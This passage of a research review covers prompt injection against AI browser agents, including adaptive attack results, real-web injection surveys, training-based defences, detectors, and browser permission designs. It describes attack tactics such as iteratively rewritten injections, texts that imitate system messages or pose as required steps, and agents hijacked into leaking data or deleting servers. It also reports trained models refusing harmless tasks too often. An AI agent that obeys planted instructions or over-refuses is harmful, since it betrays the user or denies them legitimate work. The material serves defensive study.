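Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test on newer models in *BrowseSafe++*, starting from text that people had put on real websites to redirect AI agents. Several of the researchers work at Perplexity, and the others at Purdue and Rutgers universities.

The team tested the agent on 1,024 tasks, each with a web page, a user's request about the page, and a planted instruction with a known goal. The agent worked in a sandbox, a sealed test environment with files, messages and invented private data. Before each test, the team defined success, and a program checked for it in the agent's final answer, in changes to the sandbox, or in both.

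The first attempt used the original text. If that failed, one model analysed the failure and another rewrote the injection. The rewrite could change the injection's wording, format or position, but not the user's request or the rest of the page. The team then reset the sandbox and tried again, up to 64 attempts in all. This is an adaptive attack, one that the attacker revises based on the target's behaviour. The table gives the percentage of tasks on which the attacker succeeded. An answer goal was only to change the agent's answer to the user, while a state-changing goal was to make the agent change something in the sandbox.

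| Model | All goals, original text, one attempt | Answer goals, up to 64 attempts | State-changing goals, up to 64 attempts | All goals, up to 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.05 | 40.57 | 7.90 | 30.66 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49 | 81.43 | 28.52 | 65.23 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.59 | 86.00 | 59.45 | 78.81 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.93 | 96.86 | 83.51 | 92.87 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 4.00 | 98.00 | 82.13 | 93.55 |
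| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.93 | 96.86 | 90.03 | 95.02 |
| Kimi K2 | 0.59 | 97.00 | 91.41 | 95.41 |

The original attack texts almost always failed, but the rewritten ones succeeded on between 31% and 95% of tasks. A model's result on the originals was a poor predictor of its result after rewriting. GPT-5.5 had the lowest attack success rate on the first attempt, but an adaptive attacker succeeded against it on about two-thirds of tasks. Kimi K2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 both started at 0.59% but ended almost 17 percentage points apart. Much of the attacker's progress came early. Against Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, the attacker had succeeded on 78.91% of tasks after eight attempts.

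In the laptop example, an attack on the answer could make the agent recommend the wrong shop, while a state-changing attack could make it send a message or alter a file. Most tasks had answer goals, so the figures for all goals are closer to the answer column. The state-changing column is more relevant to someone worried mainly about stolen data or unwanted purchases, and the models differ most there. An adaptive attacker got Sonnet 5 to make the change in about one in thirteen tasks, and Kimi K2 in about nine in ten.

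The seven models also tended to fail on the same tasks. The attacks succeeded against all seven on 284 tasks, or 27.73%, although Chen and colleagues ran a separate search against each model. If success against one model were unrelated to success against another, the expected figure would be about 12%, the product of the seven rates. Sonnet 5 failed on about 314 tasks, and the other six models all failed on roughly nine-tenths of those. Switching models would therefore have helped less than the separate rates imply.

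Real users may face less risk than this. The agents in the sandbox had a short instruction to treat retrieved content as external information, but they had no user approving their actions and no list of permitted sites. Some commercial products have both safeguards. An attacker also can't normally see how a stranger's agent responded to a failed attempt, but they can buy the same product, refine the attack on their own account, and post the version that works. Syros and colleagues assume such an attacker, who needs only an ordinary user account to deploy the attack.

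The table counts an attack on a task as successful if any one of the 64 attempts worked. The rates therefore measure how often repeated attempts find a text that works, not how often that text would work again on someone else's agent. MUZZLE's repeat tests suggest that such texts can be fairly reliable, but those tests covered older models and a handful of goals.

The rates for unrevised injections are much higher when partial compliance counts. In a separate test, Chen and colleagues had a model judge whether an agent had followed the planted instruction at all, counting any movement towards it, including a change of tone or an attempted action that had no effect. The agents were also told to finish the job without pausing for confirmation. Sonnet 5 followed injections on at least 19.74% of pages, compared with the 2.05% of tasks on which the unrevised injections fully achieved their goal.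 Two newer models that were not among the adaptive targets, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, followed injections on at least 15.83% and 1.59% of pages. The page rates are minimums because they include only pages on which the model also recognised the injection when asked about it separately.

### Injections on real websites

The injections in BrowseSafe++ are also evidence that people are planting instructions on ordinary sites. Of the collection's 38,675 attacked pages, 32,187 carry an injection from a page that a deployed browser agent read between September 2025 and September 2026. The rest come from an earlier benchmark, whose creators wrote the attacks themselves.

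Chen and colleagues started with about 1.15 million pages that an automatic classifier or a list of suspicious phrases had already flagged. They removed duplicates, which left 1,092,957 pages, and asked three models to judge each page twice. They kept the 58,036 pages where at least four of the six votes found a working injection, or 5.3% of these flagged pages. The paper doesn't give the total number of pages, suspicious or not, so this figure can't be used to estimate how common injections are on the web or among the pages that the agent read.

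The count later fell from 58,036 pages to 32,187 because the team discarded pages when it could not remove the private details convincingly, or when the injection did not survive in every page format from HTML to screenshot. The discarded pages may still have been harmful.

Of the observed injections, 11,713 were on news sites and blogs, 5,342 in shared documents, 4,925 on forums, 1,082 on marketplaces and 651 in emails. These counts depend on what users asked the agent to read as well as on where attackers write. The selection steps don't establish who wrote an injection or why, so a security tester's demonstration page can count the same as a criminal's. Perplexity has an interest in the subject because it makes Comet and because the paper introduces two detectors for such attacks. It also has a record of what a working agent came across, which outside researchers lack.

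*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) searched the public web for prompt injections without using an agent. The study used about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. That half contained 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts (a host is one named server, such as a shop's website).

The researchers compiled 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection and found 27,860 matches. Many were harmless, such as tutorials that discuss the attack, so they checked the matches using a mix of grouping and reading. They confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages across 285 hosts, or about one page in 124,000 and one host in 87,000.

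Khodayari and colleagues call this a lower bound. A search for known phrases misses unusual wording, most other languages and text inside images. Common Crawl also contains few pages that require a login, and its crawler would have missed any injection that a site shows only to AI agents. To collect more examples, the researchers searched two indexes of internet-connected servers for the same kind of phrase, which raised the total to 15,387 injections. The extra cases help in studying what injections look like but can't be used to estimate how common they are.

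Most of the injections had little to do with robbing the users of browser agents. The researchers allowed one injection to have several purposes and counted them as follows:

| Purpose | Injections | Typical aim |
|---|---|---|
| Disruption | 8,894 | Make an AI system produce nonsense or stop |
| Data protection | 4,093 | Forbid reuse of personal or copyrighted material |
| Identifying bots | 3,096 | Make an AI system reveal itself |
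| Unclear | 2,632 | Replace the system's task for no evident reason |
| Reputation | 1,521 | Promote a product, page or person |
| Data theft | 13 | Obtain secrets or a system's standing instructions |

The main targets were programs that collect web pages in bulk, and the most common text was an instruction to return random numbers. About half of the 15,387 injections were in HTTP headers, which a server sends with a page but the browser does not display. A harness that gives its model only an accessibility tree or a screenshot would not normally pass these on. Of the kinds of injection in the table, reputation attacks are the most similar to the laptop job, and 502 of them are demands for a positive review.

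Site operators wrote 80.6% of the injections in the Common Crawl sample. Comments and other user contributions accounted for only 220 of 12,075, so the hostile customer review in the laptop example is a rare type by this count. In BrowseSafe++, by contrast, 9,960 of the 38,675 injections were in blocks of user-written content, and 6,887 aimed to extract data. Those totals include the constructed attacks from the earlier benchmark, and the two teams used different categories, but the samples also differ. Users send agents to forums, shared documents and inboxes, some of which a public crawler cannot enter. A bulk archive would therefore be expected to contain more messages aimed at crawlers, and fewer aimed at agents, than the pages agents read.

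Injections on the public web often stay up for a long time. Khodayari and colleagues looked for older copies of the affected pages in the Internet Archive, and 65.8% of the copies from a year earlier already had an injection. Much of the injected text was also copied. Of 363 templates (groups of texts that differ only in a few words), 54 accounted for 95% of all the injections.

The researchers tested 100 of the injections by asking 13 models to summarise the page containing each one, with the page supplied in four different forms. The models followed the planted instruction in 81 of the 5,200 runs, or about 1.6%. The highest rate was 8%, for small models that received the page as plain text. Converting a page to plain text removes the signs that a passage was hidden. Models that received the full HTML followed fewer injections, but they failed on a fifth of the pages, often because the pages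 were too long for them.

This test only involved summarising, with no accounts to steal from or buttons to click. Even so, its rate was in the low single figures, like the first-attempt rates in BrowseSafe++, although the two teams used different models and different collections of real injections. Injections already on the web mostly fail against the models that researchers have tried them on. Most are also fixed strings, and the table of adaptive results suggests what could happen if attackers began to test and revise them.

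According to Khodayari and colleagues, Google analysed Common Crawl data and found that malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, described hidden and changing injections found in its own internet monitoring. Neither report estimates how common injections are, so the 32% is growth from an unstated and possibly very small base. BrowseSafe++ doesn't establish a trend either, because the number of pages collected and sampled varied from quarter to quarter. It counted 13,500 distinct new injections in the last quarter of 2025, 4,281 in the first quarter of 2026 and 7,437 in the second. New combinations of method, place and goal kept appearing in every quarter of 2026.

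### What repeated exposure adds up to

A low success rate per page can still produce a high risk for an agent that reads many hostile pages. If the attack on each page independently succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of n attacks succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. First-attempt success rates in BrowseSafe++ ranged from 0.49% to 4.00%, which would give a chance of about 22% to 87% over 50 hostile pages.

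The pages aren't independent, though. Many carry the same text, since a few dozen templates make up most of the injections on the public web. An agent that ignores a text once will probably ignore it the next time, so 50 copies of one template are much less dangerous than 50 different attacks. But an agent that obeys the text may obey it nearly every time. Some pages and tasks are also harder to attack than others. The formula can be far off in either direction. If each of 64 attempts on a task had an independent 2.05% chance of success against Sonnet 5, the attacker would have won about 73% of the tasks. The real figure was 30.66%, even though the attacker was improving the text along the way. For GPT-5.5 the same calculation gives 27%, but the real figure was 65.23%, because rewriting the text helped the attacker far more than repeating it would have.

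Fifty hostile pages is also a lot for ordinary browsing. An agent that opened 100 public pages a day and met injections at the rate Khodayari and colleagues found would come across one about every three and a half years, and it would most likely be meant for a crawler. The real frequency would be higher to the extent that the search missed injections. The estimate also assumes that the agent picks pages at random, but a user's agent visits particular shops, and an attacker can choose the same ones.

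Webmail raises the odds of a successful attack most, because an attacker who knows the user's address can send fifty different messages as easily as one. If the attacker has already refined the text on their own copy of the product, the relevant success rates are closer to those for adaptive attacks. For a goal such as forwarding a message, those rates ranged from 7.90% to 91.41%, depending on the model.

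## Can a model or a filter be trained to reject planted instructions?

Training and filtering both make planted instructions less likely to work, but in published tests neither stops an attacker who can keep revising the text. Developers can train the model to ignore instructions in web pages, mark the untrusted text in the prompt, or run a separate detector that reads each page before the agent does. Zverev and colleagues call defences like these probabilistic and say most defences now in use are of this kind.

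### Ranking instructions by source

Instruction-hierarchy training teaches a model to rank instructions by their role tags. *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's order, from highest priority to lowest, as system messages from the model's provider, messages from the application developer, messages from the user, and tool output, which includes web pages.

They define the ranking with sets. B₀ is the set of all possible responses, and Cᵢ is the set that the instructions from role i allow. Starting from the highest role, the model narrows its options one role at a time:

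- Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ, if the two sets overlap
- Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁, if they do not

If a system message forbids revealing a PIN and the user asks for it, the model can't follow both instructions, so it ignores the user's request.

Taken literally, this definition does not protect the user in the laptop example. An agent can save three prices and also forward an email, so an instruction in a review to forward the email does not conflict with the user's request. The ranking blocks that instruction only if a higher-ranked message already rules it out, for instance by telling the agent never to follow instructions from a page. Attacks often succeed without stopping the agent from completing the user's task. In one set of BrowseSafe++ runs, the agent completed the task in 182 of 194 successful state-changing attacks.

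To train a model on the ranking, Guo and colleagues wrote simple tasks. Each had a high-ranking rule, a blank space for a lower-ranking message, and a short program that checks whether the response obeyed the rule. A second model filled the space with an attack, tried it on the model in training, and revised the attack each time it failed. The model in training received a reward whenever it obeyed the rule.

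After the researchers applied this to GPT-5-Mini, its average score on 16 tests of the ranking rose from 84.1% to 94.1%, and its score on an internal set of fixed prompt injections rose from 44% to 100%. Its score on CyberSecEval 2, a public test, rose only from 88% to 91%.

A model can also score well by refusing too much. If every training task with a password rewards refusal, the model may learn to refuse whenever it sees a password. Guo and colleagues therefore added harmless tasks that look forbidden, on which a refusal counts as failure. Without those tasks, the trained model's average score for obeying the ranking was slightly higher, at 95.7%, but its score on tests for needless refusal fell from 95.0% to 83.1%.

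### StruQ, SecAlign and Meta-SecAlign

StruQ, a method from 2024, puts untrusted data in its own part of the input and fine-tunes the model (continues its training on a narrower set of examples) to ignore instructions in that part. Each example contains a real instruction and data with a planted instruction. The training minimises −log p(y_w | x), where x is the whole input and y_w is the response to the real instruction. Minimising this raises the probability the model gives to that response.

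According to Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024), in *SecAlign*, StruQ still failed more than half the time against attacks that a program had optimised. They argue that the model had learned which response to prefer but had never encountered the one to avoid. SecAlign adds that second response, y_l, which obeys the planted instruction. In the laptop example, y_w would be the next step in comparing prices and y_l would be opening the webmail. The loss is:

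L = −log σ( β log [π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)] − β log [π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)] )

Here π is the model in training and π_ref is a frozen copy from before training. Each ratio measures how much more or less likely a response has become during training. The constant β scales the difference between the two, and σ converts it to a number between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the right response gains probability relative to the wrong one. With this method, optimised attacks mostly succeeded less than 10% of the time.

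*Meta-SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) reports that SecAlign damaged larger models. SecAlign's training examples always had the planted instruction at the end of the data, so the model learned to ignore whatever instruction came last. In an agent's input, that can be the user's own request, and the model sometimes returned an empty answer. *Meta-SecAlign* fixed this by placing about half of the planted instructions at the beginning of the data. It also used the model's own earlier answers as training examples, instead of answers from an older model.

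On AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents that use tools such as a calendar and cloud storage, the change of position raised the share of tasks the model completed from 15.5% to 84.5%. The attack success rate was 1.9%, compared with 14.7% for the original model. On WASP, the web benchmark, the defended model completed 59.5% of tasks, compared with 62.2% for the original, and no attack reached its final goal.

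These methods assume that the harness labels each input correctly, which is easy if it treats the whole web page as data. But a data injection, such as a fake price in a review, contains no instruction to ignore. A model that follows its training perfectly would still use the page as a source of prices, so it could accept the fake one.

### Markers in the prompt

Spotlighting, which Hines and colleagues proposed in 2024, leaves the model unchanged. The harness adds markers to the prompt that separate trusted from untrusted text, and tells the model how to treat each. A related method, prompt sandwiching, repeats the user's request after the untrusted text so that the model is less likely to lose track of it. Both add little overhead and work with any model, but they depend on the model to follow the markers. Ye and colleagues found that writing style can outweigh role tags, which is a reason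 to doubt that the model always will.

### What the companies deploy

OpenAI deployed the instruction hierarchy in GPT-4o mini, according to the SecAlign paper. Guo and colleagues tested their newer training in an experiment on GPT-5-Mini, so the results don't describe the model in any current product. Google sells Model Armor, a proprietary detector, as a cloud service separate from Gemini in Chrome.

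BrowseSafe++, by a team mostly from Perplexity, took its pages from a deployed agent that checks pages with a language model classifier and 25 text patterns typical of injections. The paper also tests Anthropic's Claude models, but in the researchers' own harness, so the results don't measure any filter Anthropic may run in Claude in Chrome.

### Training a detector on paired pages

A detector has to distinguish planted instructions from the many legitimate ones on a web page, such as button labels and help text. If its harmful training examples come mostly from forums and its harmless ones from news sites, it may learn to recognise forums instead of injections. Yuetian Chen and colleagues avoided this in BrowseSafe++ by making two copies of every page, one with the injection and one without. The copies are otherwise identical, so only the injection can explain their different labels.

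They used the pairs to train two small detectors, together called BrowseSafe-Guard. One reads text and the other reads screenshots, and each has 0.8 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. For a page x, a detector produces a score f(x), and a higher score means that an attack is more likely. Training minimises this loss for each pair, where x⁺ is the attacked page and x⁻ its clean copy:

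L(x⁺, x⁻) = ½ [ BCE(f(x⁺), 1) + BCE(f(x⁻), 0) ] + λ Softplus(m − f(x⁺) + f(x⁻))

BCE stands for binary cross-entropy, the usual penalty for a wrong yes-or-no answer. The label 1 means "attacked" and 0 means "clean". The first BCE term is large when the attacked page scores low, and the second when the clean page scores high. Training on these two terms makes the detector judge each page independently, as it must in use.

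The last term compares the two pages. Softplus(z) is log(1 + eᶻ), which is close to zero when z is well below zero and grows steadily when z is above it. The penalty is therefore small only when the attacked page scores higher than its clean copy by clearly more than the margin m. The weight λ sets how much this comparison counts. For the text detector, m is 0.5 and λ is 0.75.

If an attacked page scores 2 and its clean copy scores 1, the detector has ranked them correctly, but the clean page's score corresponds to a 73% probability of attack, which is far too high. The loss is about 1.08, and most of it comes from the clean page's BCE term. If training lowers the clean page's score to −2, the loss falls to about 0.15.

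In use, the text detector reads a page in overlapping windows of 512 tokens and takes the highest window score as the page's score. An injection therefore counts equally wherever it is on the page, but a long harmless page has more chances to cause a false alarm.

### False alarms and missed attacks

Recall is the share of attacked pages that a detector flags. Precision is the share of flagged pages that contain an attack. F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) and is high only when both are high. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless pages that the detector flags.

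Chen and colleagues compared their text detector with large models that were given a written detection policy but no special training. Half of the 18,350 test pages contained an injection. The F1 scores and false-positive rates below are theirs, and the last two columns are calculated from them. The recall figures for Claude Opus 5.5 are approximate because it refused to classify some pages.

| Detector | Page format | F1 | False-positive rate | Recall | False alarms per 200 harmless pages |
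|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseSafe-Guard | HTML | 98.29 | 1.35% | 98% | 2.7 |
| BrowseSafe-Guard | Markdown | 93.26 | 7.40% | 94% | 14.8 |
| BrowseSafe-Guard | Accessibility tree | 92.98 | 5.77% | 92% | 11.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | HTML | 91.55 | 14.32% | 97% | 28.6 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Markdown | 91.30 | 15.10% | 97% | 30.2 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Accessibility tree | 91.55 | 13.82% | 96% | 27.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | HTML | 86.50 | 4.03% | 79% | 8.1 |
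| Claude Opus 5.5 | Markdown | 84.89 | 3.77% | 77% | 7.5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Accessibility tree | 84.44 | 4.84% | 77% | 9.7 |

BrowseSafe-Guard, a small detector, has the best F1 in every format. GPT-6 Astra catches more attacks on Markdown and the accessibility tree, but its F1 is lower because it raises far more false alarms. BrowseSafe-Guard is also much cheaper, at about $0.18 per 1,000 pages on a rented processor, compared with $18.95 to $180.61 for the leading large models.

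For a user whose agent reads 200 harmless pages a day, a false-positive rate of 1.35% means between two and three false alarms a day, or about 19 a week. A rate of 14% means 28 a day, or 196 a week. In the laptop job, the agent reads at least four pages: three shops and the notes app. If false alarms are independent, the chance that the detector wrongly flags at least one of the four is about 5% at the lower rate and 45% at the higher one. If the harness blocks flagged pages, the comparison may leave out a shop. If it asks the user instead, the user will soon get into the habit of clicking "continue".

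Real attacks are also much rarer than in the test. At the rate Khodayari and colleagues found on the public web, this user's agent would meet an injection about every 620 days. In that time the better detector would raise roughly 1,700 false alarms and the worse one more than 17,000. Inboxes and forums probably contain more injections, and ordinary pages may cause fewer false alarms than the test pages, which are clean copies of pages with attacks, but almost every alarm would still be false.

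Raising the score at which the detector flags a page reduces false alarms but lets more attacks through, because some attacked pages score lower than some harmless ones. When Chen and colleagues tried a stricter threshold on the same pages, the false-positive rate for Markdown fell from 7.40% to 0.88%, or from about 15 false alarms a day to fewer than two. But the share of missed attacks, again calculated from F1, rose from about 6% to between 16% and 17%. For HTML, missed attacks rose only from about 2% to 3%. Claude Opus 5.5 similarly raises few false alarms but misses more than a fifth of attacks.

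Converting pages to Markdown reduced recall by about 14 to 16 percentage points for role manipulation and two other subtle types of attack, but by only about 4 points for explicit commands to ignore earlier instructions. Checking each page in all three text formats and counting a flag in any of them raised DeepSeek V3.1's recall by 9.38 points, but each extra check is another chance to flag a harmless page.

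These results probably overstate how well BrowseSafe-Guard performs. Its training and test pages come from the same collection, while the large models had only a written policy. The collection also leaves out live-web attacks that the deployed agent's own checks missed, so recall on the live web could be lower.

### Recognising an injection and obeying it anyway

A model that can recognise injections may still follow them while working on a task. Chen and colleagues gave 15 models the same attacked pages in two tests. In one, the model only had to decide whether the page contained an attack. In the other, it had to complete a user's task with the page in its context. The models followed an injection in 11,035 cases, and in 8,182 of these (74.15%), the same model had flagged the page in the detection test.

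The three-quarters figure is a share of the attacks that succeeded, not of all the attacks that models recognised. GPT-6 Astra, for example, flagged nearly all the attacks and followed few of them. Models that followed an attack usually recognised it when given the detection prompt, which defined prompt injection and asked for a verdict. The task prompt did not warn them about attacks.

A harness could therefore call the model twice, first to check the page and then to do the task. On these pages, the first call would have caught about three-quarters of the injections that the models went on to follow. But it would also have raised the false alarms shown in the table, and an attacker could write text to get past both calls.

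### Fixed tests and attackers who adapt

Most of the results so far come from tests with fixed attacks, written before the defence existed or without regard to it. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Attacker Moves Second* that such tests greatly overstate how well a defence works. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 published defences with methods adapted to each one. They used programs that proposed an attack, scored the result and revised it, and ran a competition with more than 500 human participants. In the original evaluations, attacks had success rates near zero against most of the defences, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

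Spotlighting and prompt sandwiching let through as few as 1% of AgentDojo's fixed attacks, but more than 95% of adaptive attacks. On the same benchmark, Meta-SecAlign let through 2% of the fixed attacks and 96% of the adaptive ones. Adaptive attacks succeeded against StruQ in every case tested. They also got past three detectors, including Google's Model Armor, more than 90% of the time, and past a fourth, PIGuard, 71% of the time.

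The successful texts often imitated system messages or presented the attacker's task as a step that the user's request required. The second approach gets around prompt sandwiching, because repeating the user's request doesn't help if the model treats the attacker's step as part of it. It also makes detection difficult. Many of the texts contained no obvious attempt to override the user, and Nasr and colleagues say the detectors could not have flagged them without raising many more false alarms.

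Meta-SecAlign had also done better than SecAlign in its creators' tests against GCG, an optimising attack. But GCG is a general method for finding text that steers a model, and Nasr and colleagues object to relying on it without adapting it to the defence.

The adaptive attackers had advantages that a real one may lack. Nasr and colleagues gave them large amounts of computing power, and their search program received each detector's confidence score after every attempt. The researchers were testing whether a defence could fail, and say they did not set out to measure how hard it was to break. That difficulty matters a great deal to a real attacker, such as someone planting instructions in a laptop review.

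### Raising the attacker's cost

Guo and colleagues measured how training changed the effort human attackers needed. They paid 127 people to try to break the ranking rules in their tasks, with a bounty for success, and let them revise each attack as often as they liked. The attackers succeeded on 36.2% of tasks against the original GPT-5-Mini and 11.7% against the trained version, even though they made more attempts per task against the trained version (52 on average, up from 33). Adding a monitor, a second call to the same model to check each response, lowered the 11.7% to 7.1%. The success rate per attempt fell from 1.5% to 0.4% with training, and to 0.2% when the monitor was added.

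The tasks involved rules such as keeping a PIN secret, so the rates may not apply to web pages. The researchers also trained a model to attack the improved version automatically. The attacker's success rate started low and kept climbing, although more slowly when the monitor was running.

Chen and colleagues ran a similar test with a browser agent. They placed BrowseSafe-Guard in front of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, one of the models most vulnerable to their rewritten attacks, and replaced any flagged page with a notice that it was blocked. The attacker again had up to 64 attempts at each of 1,024 tasks.

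| | Without the detector | With the detector |
|---|---|---|
| Success of the original injections | 4.00% | 1.37% |
| Success within 8 attempts | 78.91% | 60.35% |
| Success within 64 attempts | 93.55% | 84.18% |
| Success within 64 attempts, state-changing goals | 82.13% | 66.67% |
| Average attempts, counting failures as 64 | 9.73 | 16.98 |
| Harmless tasks completed | 97.85% | 91.21% |

The detector blocked 94.53% of the pages with original injections, so it is useful against the copied text that is common on the public web. Nasr and colleagues also call detectors a useful but limited part of a defence.

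The benefit is smaller against a determined attacker. Seven more attempts per task is little extra work for someone testing on their own copy of the agent. The extra attempts matter more if the attacker can't test in private and each failure risks exposure. Even when nobody attacked, the agent failed on about one more harmless task in every 15 with the detector than without it.

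## Can the browser limit what a hijacked agent does?

Some defences are designed to limit the harm when planted instructions succeed. The model only proposes actions, so the harness or the browser can refuse to carry them out even when planted text has misled the model. Commercial products do this with permissions and confirmation requests. Researchers have designed stricter systems that track where each piece of text came from. All of these systems still have to allow the actions the user wants, and a hijacked agent can misuse some of those actions.

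### Permissions in current products

The simplest limit is to give the agent access to fewer accounts, as OpenAI's built-in browser does by keeping its logins separate. If the user in the laptop example signed in only to the notes app there, a hijacked agent could not open the webmail, whatever instructions the review contained. The notes would still be exposed, and so would any account the user signed in to later. Stored passwords can also undo the separation. In the MUZZLE tests, an agent used them to sign in to a second site.

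A site allowlist confines the agent to named sites, but the browser has to apply it to every page load, not just to the agent's navigation command. *ceLLMate* (Meng, Feng and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment with the browser-use library in which the agent was blocked from going directly to Hacker News but could still get there by searching on DuckDuckGo and clicking the result.

*Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes a gating function that decides which origins are relevant to each task and sorts them into two sets. The agent may read pages from read-only origins, and may also click and type on read-writable ones. Chrome doesn't send the model frames from any other origin, such as an unrelated company's advertisement. The agent can't add an origin unless the gating function, which receives no untrusted page content, approves it.

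For the laptop job, this should keep a hijacked agent out of the webmail. But the agent has to type in each shop's search box, so all three shops would need to be read-writable. A hijacked agent could therefore still post the user's delivery address as a reply to the planted review. Chrome's first release was simpler than the full design and tracked only the read-writable set.

Chrome adds a second Gemini model, the User Alignment Critic, which checks whether each proposed action serves the user's goal. The critic receives only metadata about the action, so text on a page can't reach it directly. If it rejects an action, the agent has to plan again or hand control back to the user. The critic's decision is still a model's judgement, based on less information than the model it checks has. If the user's task is to save prices in a notes app, the critic would probably not reject saving a false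 price, because the action fits the task. Google Cloud describes both the critic and the origin limits as part of Chrome's auto browse.

Chrome also asks the user to confirm some steps. It always asks before the agent opens a site on a list of sensitive sites, such as banks, or signs in with a saved password. For purchases, messages and other consequential actions, Parker says only that the agent "will try to pause", because models help to decide which actions are consequential.

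Of the five browser agents in Zenity's August 2026 presentation, Chrome held up best, according to SC Media. Chrome lets the agent open an address written by the model only if that address is already known and public, because a new one could contain private data. Zenity got Gemini to open a malicious address only by supplying it in pieces for the model to reassemble. The researchers also made Gemini delete a user's rented servers on Amazon Web Services, which seems to be the kind of consequential action that the critic and the confirmations are meant to stop. Of the five companies, only Google fixed every flaw Zenity reported.

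### Approval fatigue

Confirmation requests rely on the user to notice the harmful one. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) warn in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* that these requests can cause confirmation fatigue and let attackers deceive the user directly. Almost all of the requests, like a detector's alarms, will be about something harmless, and some, like the one from Claude in Chrome, are too vague to judge.

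A designer can reduce the number of requests to the user by deciding more cases automatically, but each automatic decision can be wrong. A fixed list of banking sites always triggers a request on those sites, but doesn't cover a purchase from a small shop. A model can recognise that purchase, but may also miss it. The research designs below try to settle more cases with fixed rules and leave only the rest to the user.

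### One model plans and another reads

In 2023 Willison proposed splitting the agent into a privileged model, which plans and acts but never receives untrusted text, and a quarantined model, which reads that text but has no tools. The privileged model uses variable names, such as "price 1", to refer to what the quarantined model extracts, and never receives the values. An instruction in a review can therefore mislead the quarantined model but can't reach the model that acts.

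An attacker can still corrupt a value the plan uses. If the plan is to email a document to an address found on a page, the attacker only needs to change the address. CaMeL, a 2025 design by Debenedetti and colleagues, adds protection against this. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes it, the privileged model writes its plan as a program in restricted Python. A separate program, the interpreter, runs the plan and tags every value with its sources and who may read it. The interpreter checks these tags before each action and can refuse to send a private document to an address from an untrusted page.

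According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo while completing a comparable number of tasks. Some of its limits come from Python. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that Python lets variables change type and errors redirect a program while it runs, making it hard to prove in advance where information can go.

FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, also tracks labels on data, an approach called information-flow control, but it lets the agent plan as it goes. Each piece of data carries an integrity label, which records whether its source is trustworthy, and a confidentiality label, which lists its permitted readers. Data derived from several sources takes the strictest combination of their labels. If Ann and Bob may read one document, and Bob and Carol may read another, only Bob may read a summary of both.

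The agent's context has a label too. Once the agent reads an untrusted email, its context becomes untrusted, and a rule can then stop it from sending messages to outside addresses. FIDES delays this label change by hiding data in variables, but only data that would make the label stricter. If the agent needs to know something about the hidden text, it can ask a quarantined model, which must answer in a fixed format.

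With suitable rules in force, FIDES stopped every AgentDojo attack. Costa and colleagues found that it completed 8% more tasks than a basic agent under the same rules with GPT-4o, and 16% more with OpenAI's o1. With the rules switched off, both agents were open to attack, and FIDES did 6.3% worse than the basic agent because its variables make the work more complicated. The labels and variables therefore protect the user only when fixed rules act on them.

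CaMeL and FIDES were designed for tools with one clear effect, such as sending an email. A browser agent mostly clicks, and a click might open a message or delete it. These designs also need labelled data, but the price, the reviews and the saved card on a shop's page all have the same origin. In addition, CaMeL's planning model has to write its plan without seeing the page the agent will operate.

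### ceLLMate, SOPGuard and UCM

Meng and colleagues avoid having to interpret clicks by checking HTTP requests, the messages that a browser sends to a website's server. On GitLab, a request to add a login key always goes to the same address, whichever button caused it. In their design, ceLLMate, a site's developers publish a list of such requests and their meanings, along with policies such as allowing an order only below a chosen amount. Before the agent starts, a model that sees only the user's task and the policies picks the ones the task needs. The user confirms them, and a Chrome extension blocks any request they don't allow.

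To test the blocking, Meng and colleagues wrote scripts that carried out 12 attacks on GitLab directly, as a fully hijacked agent would. The extension blocked all 12 and made page navigation 7% to 15% slower. The models were less reliable at choosing policies. They picked the right policies in at least 94% of tasks, but on 32 shopping tasks with details such as a spending limit, they got both the policy and the details right only 81% to 97% of the time.

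ceLLMate doesn't track whether a page influenced a request, so it can't stop an agent from misusing a permitted action. All 12 attacks needed forbidden actions, so the test doesn't measure this weakness. In the laptop example, the user would have to name the three shops, because ceLLMate grants no access for vague requests. The extension would then keep the agent out of the webmail, but a hijacked agent could still write anything it liked in the notes app.

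SOPGuard, by Wang and colleagues, adapts the same-origin policy to agents. It labels everything the agent reads with its origin. Anything the agent derives from what it has read, such as an average price, inherits the labels of its sources. Before the agent types on a page, SOPGuard compares the labels with that page's origin and asks the user to approve the action if they differ.

Wang and colleagues tested SOPGuard in BrowserOS, an open-source browser with an agent. Without SOPGuard, and with GPT-5.4 as the model, hand-written attacks moved private data between sites in 3% to 100% of runs, depending on the pair of sites. With SOPGuard, the rate was zero. Tasks took 2% to 6% longer, and the agent completed about as many.

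SOPGuard uses the agent's own model to decide which labels new text should inherit, because labeling the text with every origin the agent has visited would produce constant false alarms. In tests with up to ten origins, the labels that GPT-5.4 and o3 chose overlapped almost completely with those that people assigned. However, the model may be under an attacker's control when it labels its own output.

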